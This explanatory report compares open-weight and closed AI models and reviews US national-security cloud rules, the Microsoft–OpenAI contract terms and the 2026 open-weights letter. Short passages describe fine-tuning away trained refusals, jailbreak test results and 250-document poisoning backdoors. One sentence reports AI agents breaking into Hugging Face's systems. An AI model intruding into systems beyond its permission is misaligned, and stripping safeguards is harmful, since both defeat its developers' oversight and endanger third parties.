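# Releasing open-weight AI models and supplying frontier models to US national security agencies through any cloud

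## Open weights, hosted access and national security customers

A company that trains a large AI model can keep it on servers and answer requests over a network, or it can publish the model's files for anyone to download. US military and intelligence agencies use both kinds of model, and they do their classified work on networks separate from the public internet. In October 2025 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, revised its contract with Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI and its cloud supplier. The new terms let OpenAI release the files of some models and sell access to national security agencies on any company's cloud. The value of these permissions depends partly on who controls a model once it runs outside the developer's own servers.

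### Weights, and what "open" means

A large language model consists of a very big file of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them. The weights start out more or less random, and training adjusts them a little at a time, over an enormous quantity of text, so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2026, has about 2.8 trillion weights. Anyone who has a model's weights and suitable hardware can run it without asking permission. Even in a heavily compressed format that uses half a byte per weight, Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, so running it requires a server full of specialised chips. People without the weights have to send requests to somebody who has them.

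The weights of a closed model stay with its developer or the companies that host it, and users can reach the model only as a service. Programmers usually do this through an application programming interface (API). Their software sends text to a server, which runs the model and sends back the answer. Most of the strongest American models, called frontier models, are closed.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and alter. Open-source AI has a stricter definition, published in 2024 by the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard definition of open-source software. It requires developers to release the code that processed the data, trained the model and runs it, along with enough detail about the training data for others to build something similar, though not the data itself. Most models loosely called open source don't meet this definition,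 because their developers publish only the weights. Apertus, which a Swiss consortium released in September 2025, is one of the few large language models whose developers published everything. The missing code and data matter less for control than for research, because the weights alone are enough to run and change a model.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's capstone at Tsinghua University, describes access as a spectrum that runs from models a company uses only internally, through hosted services and APIs, to releases of weights, data and code together. Some developers give weights only to applicants who meet conditions. Zhang nonetheless draws one hard line, at the point where the public can download the weights. A developer that stops short of that point can still update its safety filters, watch for misuse, cut off a customer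 or shut the model down, but it can't do any of these things to copies the public has downloaded.

### Why nobody can recall a release

A downloaded model is a file that runs without contacting the developer. The developer can delete its download page, but other people will have copied the file to their own machines and to other sites. If researchers later find a flaw, the developer can publish a corrected version, but the flawed one stays in circulation.

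A licence does little to help a developer control a model once its weights are released. Meta released its Llama models under terms that ruled out military use outside the United States, but researchers with links to the Chinese army still adapted an early version into a military intelligence tool called ChatBIT. Meta could object, and perhaps sue, but it could not stop the copy from running.

Anyone who holds the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change how it behaves. This takes far less data and computing than the original training. A hospital might fine-tune a model on radiology reports, while someone else might fine-tune the same model to answer requests that its developer had trained it to refuse. Filters and monitors run on the developer's servers, outside the model, so anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. Trained refusals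 are part of the weights, so they remain after download, but a determined user can try to train them out and, as Zhang points out, can do so in secret.

The same capstone, drawing on earlier work by Kapoor and colleagues, lists five properties that distinguish downloadable models: wider access, more room to customise, the ability to run and adapt them locally, and the developer's inability to withdraw them or to monitor their use. An intelligence agency could reasonably count all five as advantages. It is unlikely to want a vendor that can read its queries, and even less likely to want one that can withdraw the tool.

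Because a release is final, developers try to judge the danger beforehand, often in terms of capability thresholds and marginal risk. A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer or government requires extra safeguards or withholds release. Zhang cites Anthropic's decision to keep its Mythos model from the general public because of its skill at cyberattacks. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what is already possible with existing models and tools, so any estimate depends on which tools count as existing, and analysts often struggle to agree on that.

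### Who counts as a national security customer

People in the industry use the phrase "national security customers" loosely. In Nextgov's *AWS launches second secret cloud region for defense, intel customers* (2025), these customers "include U.S. intelligence agencies and the Defense Department", which doesn't specify who else qualifies. The legal definition is more exact, but it applies to computer systems, not to the agencies that buy them.

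Under section 3552 of the U.S. Code's *Title 44*, an information system is a national security system if an agency runs it, or a contractor or other organisation runs it on an agency's behalf, and it meets at least one of these conditions:

- its function or use involves intelligence activities;
- it involves code-making or code-breaking related to national security;
- it involves command and control of military forces;
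- it involves equipment integral to a weapon;
- it is critical to directly carrying out a military or intelligence mission;
- rules for classified information protect it at all times.

Congress excluded routine business software, such as payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management, but only from the condition about critical missions. An ordinary Army payroll program on an unclassified network is therefore outside the definition, but a logistics program that the Army keeps classified at all times still falls within it.

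Civilian departments also own national security systems. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), which sets cybersecurity policy for all such systems, went to the secretaries of Agriculture and Education as well as the military and intelligence chiefs, and it has the Office of Management and Budget oversee civilian agencies' compliance. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued a week earlier, sets AI policy for the "national security enterprise". That term covers the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), the intelligence agencies, and any other agencies that develop, deploy or use national security systems "or otherwise serve a national ...". The CIA is a national security customer by any definition. A civilian department with a single classified network belongs to the enterprise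 under NSPM-11's wording, but someone starting from the statute could argue that only its purchases for that network are national security business.

### Impact levels and isolated clouds

Once a system qualifies, there are fewer places it may run. The Pentagon grades cloud services by impact level, which combines how sensitive the data is with how much harm would follow if someone leaked it, corrupted it or made it unavailable. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) runs the scheme, and its *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025) sets out four levels, numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6. The last column below lists the parts of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, that are authorized at each level, according to AWS's *Department of Defense Cloud Service Provider Security Requirements Guide*. A region is a cluster of data centres that AWS runs as a unit.

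| Impact level | Data it covers | Authorized AWS regions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Public information and unclassified data of low sensitivity | US East, US West, GovCloud |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, which law or policy requires agencies to safeguard | GovCloud |
| 5 | Controlled information that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | GovCloud |
| 6 | Classified information up to Secret | Secret Region |

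At level 2, military users can share a cloud with businesses and the public and reach it over the internet. DISA requires at least level 5 for data from national security systems, so Pentagon systems that meet the statutory definition cannot use the ordinary commercial service. Amazon supplies cloud services at level 5, and Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization* covers that level too.

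Level 6 requires more of the provider, which has to dedicate the whole infrastructure to government use and keep it separate from its other infrastructure. Users connect through SIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for Secret data, or through other approved circuits. Only a company under contract to a federal agency may offer such a service. DISA notes that a level 6 cloud does not count as commercially available, even though it should be a close or exact copy of the provider's commercial product.

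Approval comes in two stages. DISA first grants a provisional authorization, and then an official responsible for the particular military system accepts the risk of using the service for that system. The authorization covers a specific service, not the company that sells it. If company A runs its software on company B's approved cloud, A gets credit for B's security controls, but A's software still needs its own assessment and authorization. From level 4 upward, a part of the Defense Department also has to sponsor the application. A company with the commercial right to sell its model on any cloud therefore still needs these approvals before the Pentagon can use the model.

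The Pentagon's scale stops at Secret, and for anything higher DISA refers military users to clouds that the intelligence agencies have approved. AWS opened GovCloud, its first region for government customers, in 2011, a Top Secret region in 2014 and a Secret region in 2017. It later added a second Secret region in the western United States (AWS, 2025). The company describes its Top Secret region as the first "air-gapped" commercial cloud accredited for classified work, meaning one with no connection to outside networks. US citizens with security clearances staff it around the clock.

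Until recently these sealed regions mostly served agencies, and defense contractors with classified programs generally had to build and maintain their own separate computer rooms. Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* (2026) reports that Amazon has opened a level 6 cloud to cleared contractors and research institutions, and that Northrop Grumman is the first contractor to use it. Amazon expects setting up a classified environment to take days instead of months.

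### One model under three arrangements

Suppose a developer has trained one model, and a Navy office wants it to summarise maintenance reports.

If the office uses the public API, each report goes to servers run by the developer or its cloud partner. The developer can log the request, block it, swap in a newer model overnight or close the account. The office gets the latest version at once, but it can send only material fit for a commercial service.

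If the reports are Secret, the developer can arrange for a cloud provider to host the same model in a classified region. The weights remain closed to the public, but they are on machines that the developer's ordinary monitoring systems cannot reach. Someone has to transfer each new version into the region and get it approved. The model keeps its trained refusals, but external filters work only if someone installs them there. How much the cloud operator can see depends on the setup. DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025) calls for the customer to be able to hold the only encryption keys to its stored data, and for a written agreement that divides security duties between customer and provider. Encrypting stored data does not determine who can see it while the model is processing it. AWS (2026) claims "zero operator access" for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in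 GovCloud, but this is a vendor's description of an unclassified region.

If the developer has published the weights, the Navy can download them, move them onto its own classified machines and fine-tune them on old maintenance reports. The developer might never know that the Navy, or a foreign navy, had done this.

The table compares the public API, published weights and the classified region. Zhang's account of what developers keep and lose supports most entries for the first two. The entries for the classified region are inferences from the isolation rules and White House policy, and individual contracts may divide the powers differently.

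| Who can... | Public API | Hosted in a classified region | Published weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| see its use | The developer, and the host to the extent their agreement allows | The agency; the host or developer only as far as the contract, clearances and technical setup allow | Whoever runs the copy |
| update it | The developer, at any time | The developer supplies a new version, which cleared staff must install | Each holder, for its own copy |
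| refuse a request | The developer, through filters and trained refusals | Trained refusals still apply; the parties decide on filters | Each holder; trained refusals last until someone removes them |
| switch it off | The developer or the host | Whoever operates the servers, within limits the government sets | Each holder, for its own copy |
| alter it | The developer; customers only through any fine-tuning it sells | Whoever has access to the weights, as the contract allows | Anyone with a copy and the hardware |

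The parties have the most to negotiate in the classified column. Since June 2026, White House policy has been that no company should be able to disable a model that a mission depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. That demand is central to the dispute over vendor control. An agency can also combine two of the arrangements by running published weights inside a classified cloud region. The cloud company still operates the machines, but the developer has no control over the model.

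## What the Microsoft–OpenAI contract allows

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft long limited which of these arrangements OpenAI could offer and to whom. The companies have described the terms mainly in short blog posts. The October 2025 post has one sentence on open weights and one on national security customers. As a result, much of the commentary on those terms is guesswork.

### Microsoft's exclusive rights, 2019 to 2025

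Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, when it put in $1 billion and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI then trained its models and ran its API on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. In 2020 Microsoft took an exclusive licence to GPT-3, OpenAI's strongest language model at the time. The companies extended the partnership in 2023. Microsoft has committed $13 billion to OpenAI and paid $11.9 billion of it, according to a report by the Polish technology site CentrumXP on Microsoft's accounts for the year to June 2026.

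Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computers, the only cloud company that could host its API, and the holder of a licence to its models that OpenAI could not also grant to Amazon or Google. The exclusive right to supply computers weakened first. In January 2025, when OpenAI announced Stargate, a data-centre venture with SoftBank and Oracle, Microsoft accepted a right of first refusal on new capacity instead. OpenAI could then rent computers elsewhere after giving Microsoft the chance to provide them, but the API stayed on Azure.

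The API right mattered most to government buyers. An agency that had built its systems on Amazon's classified cloud could not get OpenAI's API there. Washington Technology's *OpenAI announces availability across cloud providers* traces Microsoft's role in supplying OpenAI's products to federal agencies to the 2023 agreement.

Microsoft's exclusive rights were to last until OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). The original 2019 contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. It defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). OpenAI's board had the power to declare that the company had reached AGI, so a decision by Microsoft's partner could end its exclusivity.

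### The agreement of 28 October 2025

OpenAI needed Microsoft's support to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The two companies agreed on the conversion and rewrote their contract at the same time. Microsoft's stake in the new company was about 27 percent, worth roughly $135 billion. OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft (2025) published the same list of terms.

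Microsoft kept its exclusive licence and Azure's exclusivity for the API until AGI, but an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on computing, and OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. OpenAI could also develop some products with other companies. API products developed this way had to run on Azure, while non-API products could run on any cloud. Fortune (2025) reported that the deal "ends Microsoft's exclusive cloud rights", which is too broad because the API remained exclusive to Azure.

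The October terms made an exception that let OpenAI sell API access to US government national security customers "regardless of the cloud provider". For example, OpenAI could offer its API to a Navy office on Amazon's cloud, but a bank using the same cloud still had to get the API through Azure. The companies did not explain the exception. PPC Land, a marketing news site, inferred that some government work needs particular infrastructure that Azure doesn't provide. This is a guess, but it is plausible, since an agency with classified data already in one cloud has good reason not to move it.

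The exception covered only the US government, so an allied defence ministry did not qualify. A contractor such as Northrop Grumman, working on classified programs in Amazon's cloud for industry, may not have qualified either, because it does national security work but is not part of the government. The companies did not define "national security customers", so they could also have disagreed about whether the term included a civilian department with one classified network.

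Some months later, OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, and Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the October terms still held. In it, Microsoft described Azure as the exclusive host of "stateless" OpenAI APIs. A stateless API keeps no memory of earlier requests, so the customer's software has to send all the relevant context each time. Amazon could work with OpenAI on other kinds of service, but any stateless calls made to OpenAI models through the partnership would run on Azure. The companies did not repeat the national security exception, but they presumably confirmed it by confirming the October terms.

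Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. Its rights to research, meaning OpenAI's confidential methods, end in 2030 or when an expert panel verifies AGI, whichever comes first. The companies excluded model weights from "research" and added that Microsoft keeps its rights to them, so the 2032 date most naturally applies to weights. However, the news article *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* applies the earlier end date to them, and Lockwood, who summarised the terms on his website, calls the wording unclear.

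An exclusive licence would explain why OpenAI needed permission to publish weights, since it could hardly offer the public a model it had licensed exclusively to Microsoft. This is an inference made without seeing the licence, but the permission clause would otherwise look odd in an agreement with a cloud supplier.

### Three readings of "requisite capability criteria"

The permission reads in full: "OpenAI is now able to release open weight models that meet requisite capability criteria." The companies did not publish the criteria or say who sets them and who decides whether a model meets them. News outlets paraphrased the permission differently. The Decoder used "certain criteria", TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* used "capability standards", and TelecomTalk added the word "safety", which is not in the original. Because all three were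 paraphrasing the same sentence, these differences are not evidence of what the contract says.

The criteria might be a safety ceiling, allowing OpenAI to publish a model only if its dangerous abilities stayed below some level. AI developers do use "capability" this way when they set capability thresholds. But in the same list, the companies used the phrase "appropriate safety guardrails" in the term on Microsoft's rights to models developed after AGI. They could have used the word "safety" in the open-weight clause if they had meant it.

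OpenAI had also put safety oversight in a different agreement. The day before the Microsoft deal, it signed a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), whose office was reviewing the restructuring. Under the memorandum, a safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent oversees how the company develops and deploys its models. The nonprofit and the company also agreed to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right". Microsoft could still have wanted its own safety condition in addition to this oversight, especially as it sells OpenAI's models under its own name.

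A commercial motive for a ceiling on capability is easier to find. If OpenAI had published the weights of its best model in November 2025, Amazon could have downloaded them, run them on its own servers and charged for access. Azure's exclusivity would not have stopped this, because Amazon would have been selling its own service, not OpenAI's. Microsoft would have lost Azure customers and probably part of the revenue share that OpenAI pays it. CentrumXP puts Microsoft's revenue from its commercial agreements with OpenAI at $24.1 billion for the year to June 2026, including Azure services and revenue-share payments. A small or dated open model would threaten little of that revenue, so Microsoft had reason to allow releases up to some level of capability and block those above it.

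Gartner's *The Next Chapter of Microsoft—OpenAI* (2025), an analyst firm's summary, is consistent with this account but does not endorse it. According to the summary, Azure keeps exclusive access to the frontier APIs, while OpenAI gains permission to release open weights.

Microsoft's public support for open models is compatible with a commercial ceiling. The company signed an open letter in favour of open weights with Meta, Nvidia and more than 20 others. The Decoder's *Microsoft's open-weight AI push is so obviously an Azure play it hurts* attributes this to self-interest, since customers who run open models need a cloud to run them on. In its own case for open weights, Microsoft recommends that organisations save frontier models for the hardest problems and use smaller, specialised ones for everything else. Microsoft sells access to frontier models, so it could hold that view and still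 not want OpenAI to give one away.

The ordinary meaning of the words points towards a minimum standard. Meeting a requirement usually means reaching it, and someone drafting a cap would more likely write that a model must not exceed a limit. But criteria can also set an upper bound, as when a lorry must be light enough to cross a weak bridge. A minimum also lacks an obvious purpose. A weak free model would do Microsoft almost no harm, and OpenAI would not need a contract to stop it from damaging its own reputation. The companies may have wanted to protect a shared reputation, or wanted open releases good enough to compete with Chinese ones, but neither has said so.

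Reading the clause as a commercial ceiling best explains why it is in this contract, even though the wording fits a minimum slightly better. The contract may also combine several tests. The safety reading has the least support, although people familiar with AI policy are likely to think of it first.

### Why gpt-oss is a puzzle

OpenAI had already released two open-weight language models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025. If it was only "now able" to release such models in late October, it is unclear what allowed the August release.

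The release did not surprise Microsoft. In July 2025, Warren (2025) reported in *OpenAI's open language model is imminent*, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI was preparing an open-weight model that would be available from providers other than OpenAI and Azure. He expected it to further strain relations between OpenAI and Microsoft because they were renegotiating their contract. Microsoft also offered the models on Azure when they came out.

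OpenAI had also released open weights before gpt-oss. It published the full weights of GPT-2 in November 2019, a few months after Microsoft's first investment, and those of Whisper, a speech recognition model, in 2022. The earlier contract may have allowed some open releases, or Microsoft may have agreed to each one. OpenAI might also have released the weights without permission and resolved the issue in the October agreement, but there is no public sign of a dispute.

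*Expert panel will determine AGI arrival* says the October deal "codifies" OpenAI's ability to release models like gpt-oss. This is a reporter's interpretation, but a sensible one. On this view, "now able" means that OpenAI no longer had to ask about each model, provided the model met the criteria. The change was still useful, since a company planning a series of open models doesn't want to negotiate with its largest outside investor before each release.

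The gpt-oss release doesn't help much in choosing among the readings. OpenAI had tested the model for dangerous abilities, so it could have fallen under a safety ceiling. It was also capable enough to meet most minimum standards. Two days after the release, OpenAI launched GPT-5, a stronger closed model, so gpt-oss posed little threat to Microsoft's paid access. It would be more informative if OpenAI published the weights of a frontier model or Microsoft refused to allow a release.

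### The amendment of 27 April 2026

Six months later the companies changed the contract again. OpenAI (2026) announced that it could now serve all its products to customers on any cloud, and that Microsoft's licence to its models and products, which still runs through 2032, would no longer be exclusive. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026), Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell the models and in return stopped paying OpenAI a share of the revenue from reselling them. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of technological progress, so a declaration of AGI no longer affects them.

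| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| API access on other clouds | Only for US national security customers | For all customers |
| Priority for Azure | API exclusive to Azure until AGI, apart from the exception | Products ship first on Azure, with an exception |
| Microsoft's licence | Exclusive until AGI; rights run through 2032 | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments | Until a panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |
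| Open-weight releases | Models that meet "requisite capability criteria" | No term announced |

The national security exception is now largely redundant. OpenAI can serve all its products to all customers on any cloud, which includes everything the exception allowed. The bank in the earlier example can now use OpenAI's API on Amazon's cloud, just as the Navy office can. Northrop Grumman can too, whether or not it counts as a government customer, and an allied ministry can buy on the same contractual terms. Amazon announced OpenAI models on its platform the day after the amendment.

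The contract still affects timing, because OpenAI's products ship first on Azure "unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Read literally, this exception lets OpenAI ship elsewhere first only if Microsoft both lacks the capability and declines to build it. If Microsoft couldn't yet support a product but wanted to, OpenAI might have to wait. Washington Technology's summary omits "chooses not to", which makes the exception sound wider than the published wording.

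Azure's head start could matter to an agency that needs a new model quickly on another company's classified cloud. OpenAI did not announce how long the head start lasts, or whether it can supply a model to a rival's classified region once the model has launched on Azure's public cloud. When OpenAI announced the national security exception in October, it did not say that Azure had to get models first. If that exception is still in force, OpenAI could argue that it may serve the agency without waiting for Azure. The companies have not announced whether the exception still applies, so it is safer to call it "largely redundant" than "obsolete".

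The amendment's effect on open weights is less clear, because the announcement doesn't mention them. Terms that an amendment doesn't change normally stay in force, so the capability criteria may still apply unchanged. But the announcement is a summary, and the companies could have removed or rewritten the clause without saying so.

Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive in April, and a company that has granted a non-exclusive licence can normally license the same thing to others. If OpenAI needed permission to publish weights because Microsoft held exclusive rights to them, that reason no longer applies. The criteria would then restrict OpenAI only if it had separately promised to follow them.

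Microsoft also still has a commercial reason to want a ceiling, but a weaker one than before. OpenAI can now sell through Amazon, so Azure no longer has a monopoly for a free model to undermine. Microsoft still owns a large part of OpenAI and collects a share of its revenue, and it would lose on both if customers downloaded a free model instead of paying for one, though the cap limits how much revenue share it can lose.

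### Where the missing definition might be

Public companies have to disclose a good deal about important contracts, but the obvious places in Microsoft's securities filings do not define the criteria. In October 2025 Microsoft (2025) attached the announcement to a report for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, but the attachment only reproduces the blog post. The overview in Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report for the year to June 2026, covers the OpenAI partnership in one paragraph. Microsoft confirms there that it extended the partnership in October 2025 and April 2026, receives revenue-share payments and holds rights to OpenAI's models and infrastructure. The paragraph contains nothing about open weights or national security customers.

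OpenAI is privately held and does not publish annual reports like Microsoft's. If it sells shares to the public, it will have to disclose its material contracts. However, US rules let companies black out sensitive details, which might well include a list of capability criteria.

Musk's lawsuit made more of the companies' private documents public than any filing has. The 2019 contract may show whether OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to publish weights in the early years, which would help with the gpt-oss puzzle, but it can't define a phrase that the companies announced in 2025.

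The trial also left open whether OpenAI had a duty to publish its technology. Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reported that Musk's lawyer accused OpenAI's leaders of enriching themselves while failing to open-source the technology as its founding charter required. The jurors found that Musk had waited too long to bring his claims, according to The American Lawyer's *Litigators of the Week* (2026).

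## The case for releasing open weights widely

In July 2026, OpenAI joined a public campaign to keep it legal to publish AI models. The campaign's main document is an open letter dated 24 July, whose signers include Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. It had 25 signers at first. Microsoft steered the drafting, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

### The letter of July 2026

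The Chinese company Moonshot AI had launched Kimi K3 eight days earlier. The launch rattled investors and led officials in Washington to talk of acting against Chinese AI, as Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, reported. The signers mentioned neither China nor Moonshot. In Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the first published version, they asked policymakers to:

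- help startups and researchers get computing power;
- invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods;
- avoid "premature restrictions" on open models;
- use targeted rules against unlawful copying of closed models, and leave distillation (training one model on another's outputs) available as a general technique.

All of these requests are for governments. No signer promised to publish a model.

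Most of the first signers stood to gain from cheap, plentiful open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, Dell sells servers, and Microsoft rents out both through its cloud. Meta, Mistral and Reflection build open models, and Hugging Face runs the main site for sharing them. Perplexity and Replit sell products that depend on AI models, so cheaper models would cut their costs. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* listed OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which all sell closed models, as the major companies that did not sign.

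OpenAI and Google signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Both publish smaller open models, and Google has a cloud business. Amazon signed too, and by 3 August the letter had more than 270 names. The signers' interests are a reason to check their claims, especially since the letter contains no data.

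### Competition among hosts

When a developer publishes weights under a permissive licence, any company with suitable servers can sell access to the model, whereas the developer of a closed model decides who may sell it. Companies hosting the same open model offer nearly the same product, so customers can switch to the cheapest, and a host that charges far more than its costs loses business. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a paper from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York, concludes that this competition pushes prices towards the cost of computing.

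Kimi K3 cost less than its nearest closed rivals. AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word. Moonshot charged $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million of output, according to The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*. OpenAI charged $5 and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic charged $10 and $50 for Claude Fable 5. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave K3 57 points on its index of general ability, against 59 for Sol and 60 for Fable 5. It also found that K3 made up answers more often than its predecessor, but also answered more questions correctly.

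K3 saved less money per finished task than per token. Artificial Analysis spent an average of $0.94 per test task with K3 and $1.04 with Sol, so K3 presumably needed more tokens to do the same job.

Moonshot set K3's launch price before anyone else could run the model, so competition among hosts can't explain it. Moonshot released the weights on 27 July. That day Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven providers offering K3 on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models. Most of them charged the same as Moonshot. The licence may be one reason. A company that sells access to models, and whose group earns more than $20 million in any 12 months, has to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Amazon, for instance, could not download K3 and undercut Moonshot without one.

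The problem with the price argument is that frontier models are expensive to train, and if hosts drive the price down to the cost of computing, the developer earns nothing towards the next one. Shepard says companies like OpenAI concentrate on closed models because they need to recover development costs. Moonshot's licence looks like an attempt to avoid the problem by limiting competition among hosts.

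Supporters of open weights can reply that some developers have other ways to make money from their models. Alibaba offers its open Qwen models to businesses through its own cloud, and Nvidia publishes models that help it sell chips. Other Chinese open models are also still much cheaper than K3. Artificial Analysis spent $0.32 per task on GLM-5.2 and $0.04 on DeepSeek V4 Pro, though these comparisons do not separate the effect of competing hosts from differences between the models. The argument that open weights lower prices is strongest for permissively licensed models from companies with another source of income, since a startup that depends on revenue from its models has good reason to restrict rival hosts.

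### Inspection by outsiders

The signers also argue, as advocates of open-source software do, that flaws are found sooner when more people can look for them. Researchers with the weights can test a model as often as they like, study its internal calculations and try out fixes without asking the developer. The signers add that defenders of computer systems need models as capable as the attackers', and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

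In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to the Manhattan Institute, safeguards on frontier models blocked the staff's requests for help analysing the attack. They finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own servers. This is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model that won't refuse them. But attackers want such models too, and Anthropic, which declined to sign the letter, disputes that wide access favours defenders. Closed developers could also give vetted security teams a version with fewer refusals.

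Outside testers have found serious flaws in Chinese open models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's most secure model with common jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). The model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American reference models. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50 percent more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the prompt mentioned subjects such as Tibet. Researchers could run most of these tests through an API, but if they have the weights, the developer can't block them or change the model partway through.

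The comparison with software has limits, though, because nobody can read trillions of weights line by line as programmers read source code, and developers seldom publish the training data. Researchers at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute showed that as few as 250 poisoned training documents can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. The Manhattan Institute considers it difficult, perhaps impossible, to verify that a model has no such hidden instructions. It also notes that there is no public evidence of a state-planted backdoor in a Chinese model, but this is only mildly reassuring because backdoors are so hard to find.

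Supporters can reply that closed models may also contain backdoors, which outsiders have even less chance of finding. This is true, but a developer could let selected inspectors examine the weights without publishing them. Publishing the weights also lets people the developer would not have selected examine them, including its critics and competitors.

### Private and offline use

Organizations can run open-weight models on their own machines. This helps when a hospital isn't allowed to send patient records to an outside company, or when a ship at sea has no reliable connection. Hugging Face (2026) similarly argues that governments can fine-tune an open model on local data under their own laws and depend less on foreign clouds.

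A downloaded copy also protects users from losing access. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, mentions a brief ban in summer 2026 on overseas access to Anthropic's Fable 5. A foreign company that had built its product on Fable 5 would have had to find a replacement or wait. A similar ban could not have switched off a copy of Qwen running on the company's own servers.

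Closed developers can meet some of this demand. They can install a model in an isolated environment, as they do in classified cloud regions, and agree by contract not to look at the customer's data. This requires putting the weights on machines the customer trusts, but not making them public.

However, developers are likely to do this only for large customers. A rural clinic has little bargaining power, but it can run a small open model on an ordinary computer. Small models, those with fewer than 10 billion weights, account for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked in *The ATOM Report*. The clinic could not run K3 itself, so it would have to rent access from a host and let its records leave the building. Private use is therefore a strong reason to publish small and medium-sized models, but a weaker reason to publish frontier models, which usually only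 governments and large organisations can afford to run themselves.

### How far Chinese models lead

The signers warn that restrictions could "drive innovation overseas", and others explicitly name China. They argue that people around the world will build on open models whatever American companies do, that they will choose the best ones available, and that Chinese companies will keep publishing theirs. If so, an American company that withholds its weights only slightly reduces the supply of capable open models, and more of the world's software ends up running on Chinese ones.

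*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes how adoption of Chinese models can reinforce itself. Most Chinese labs publish their weights and charge little, so more people use the models, which helps the labs improve them and attract more users. The Manhattan Institute worries that these users will be exposed to misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. It cites government tests in which DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of these narratives as American models did.

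Several widely quoted figures put Chinese models ahead, but they count different things.

| Figure | Source | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models, 723 million of American ones | Lambert and Brand | About 1,500 language models on Hugging Face, November 2023 to March 2026 |
| Chinese models: 41 percent of downloads | Hugging Face | Its own site, over roughly the year to early 2026 |
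| Qwen: more than 3 billion downloads | Apparently Alibaba, through Rai | Six months to August 2026, with no method given |
| Google: 418 million downloads; Meta: 227 million | Hugging Face, through Rai | Its own site, 2026 up to August |
| Chinese models: 72.7 percent of tokens | Lambert and Brand, from OpenRouter's data | The ten most-used open models on OpenRouter, January 2026 |

Alibaba's 3 billion figure calls for the most caution. Lambert and Brand counted 153.6 million Qwen downloads in February 2026. Six months at that rate would come to about 920 million, so either downloads more than tripled or Alibaba counted more broadly. The second is plausible because Lambert and Brand count only Hugging Face downloads and leave out several kinds of model. Dividing Alibaba's number by Google's or Meta's therefore doesn't give a reliable measure of Qwen's lead.

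The 41 percent figure comes from Hugging Face's spring report. The Manhattan Institute pairs it with 36.5 percent for American models, a number that does not appear in the report's text. Hugging Face's report also puts independent and unaffiliated developers at 39 percent of downloads in 2025. The three shares add up to more than 100 percent, so they can't all be parts of the same total. The national shares may exclude models with no clear home country, or assign them to the country of the model they are based on.

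Counts of derivatives, the models people make by altering an existing one, vary just as much. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 for Qwen, while Constellation Research quotes 151,448 from Hugging Face's August report. In March, Hugging Face counted about 113,000, or more than 200,000 including every model tagged "Qwen".

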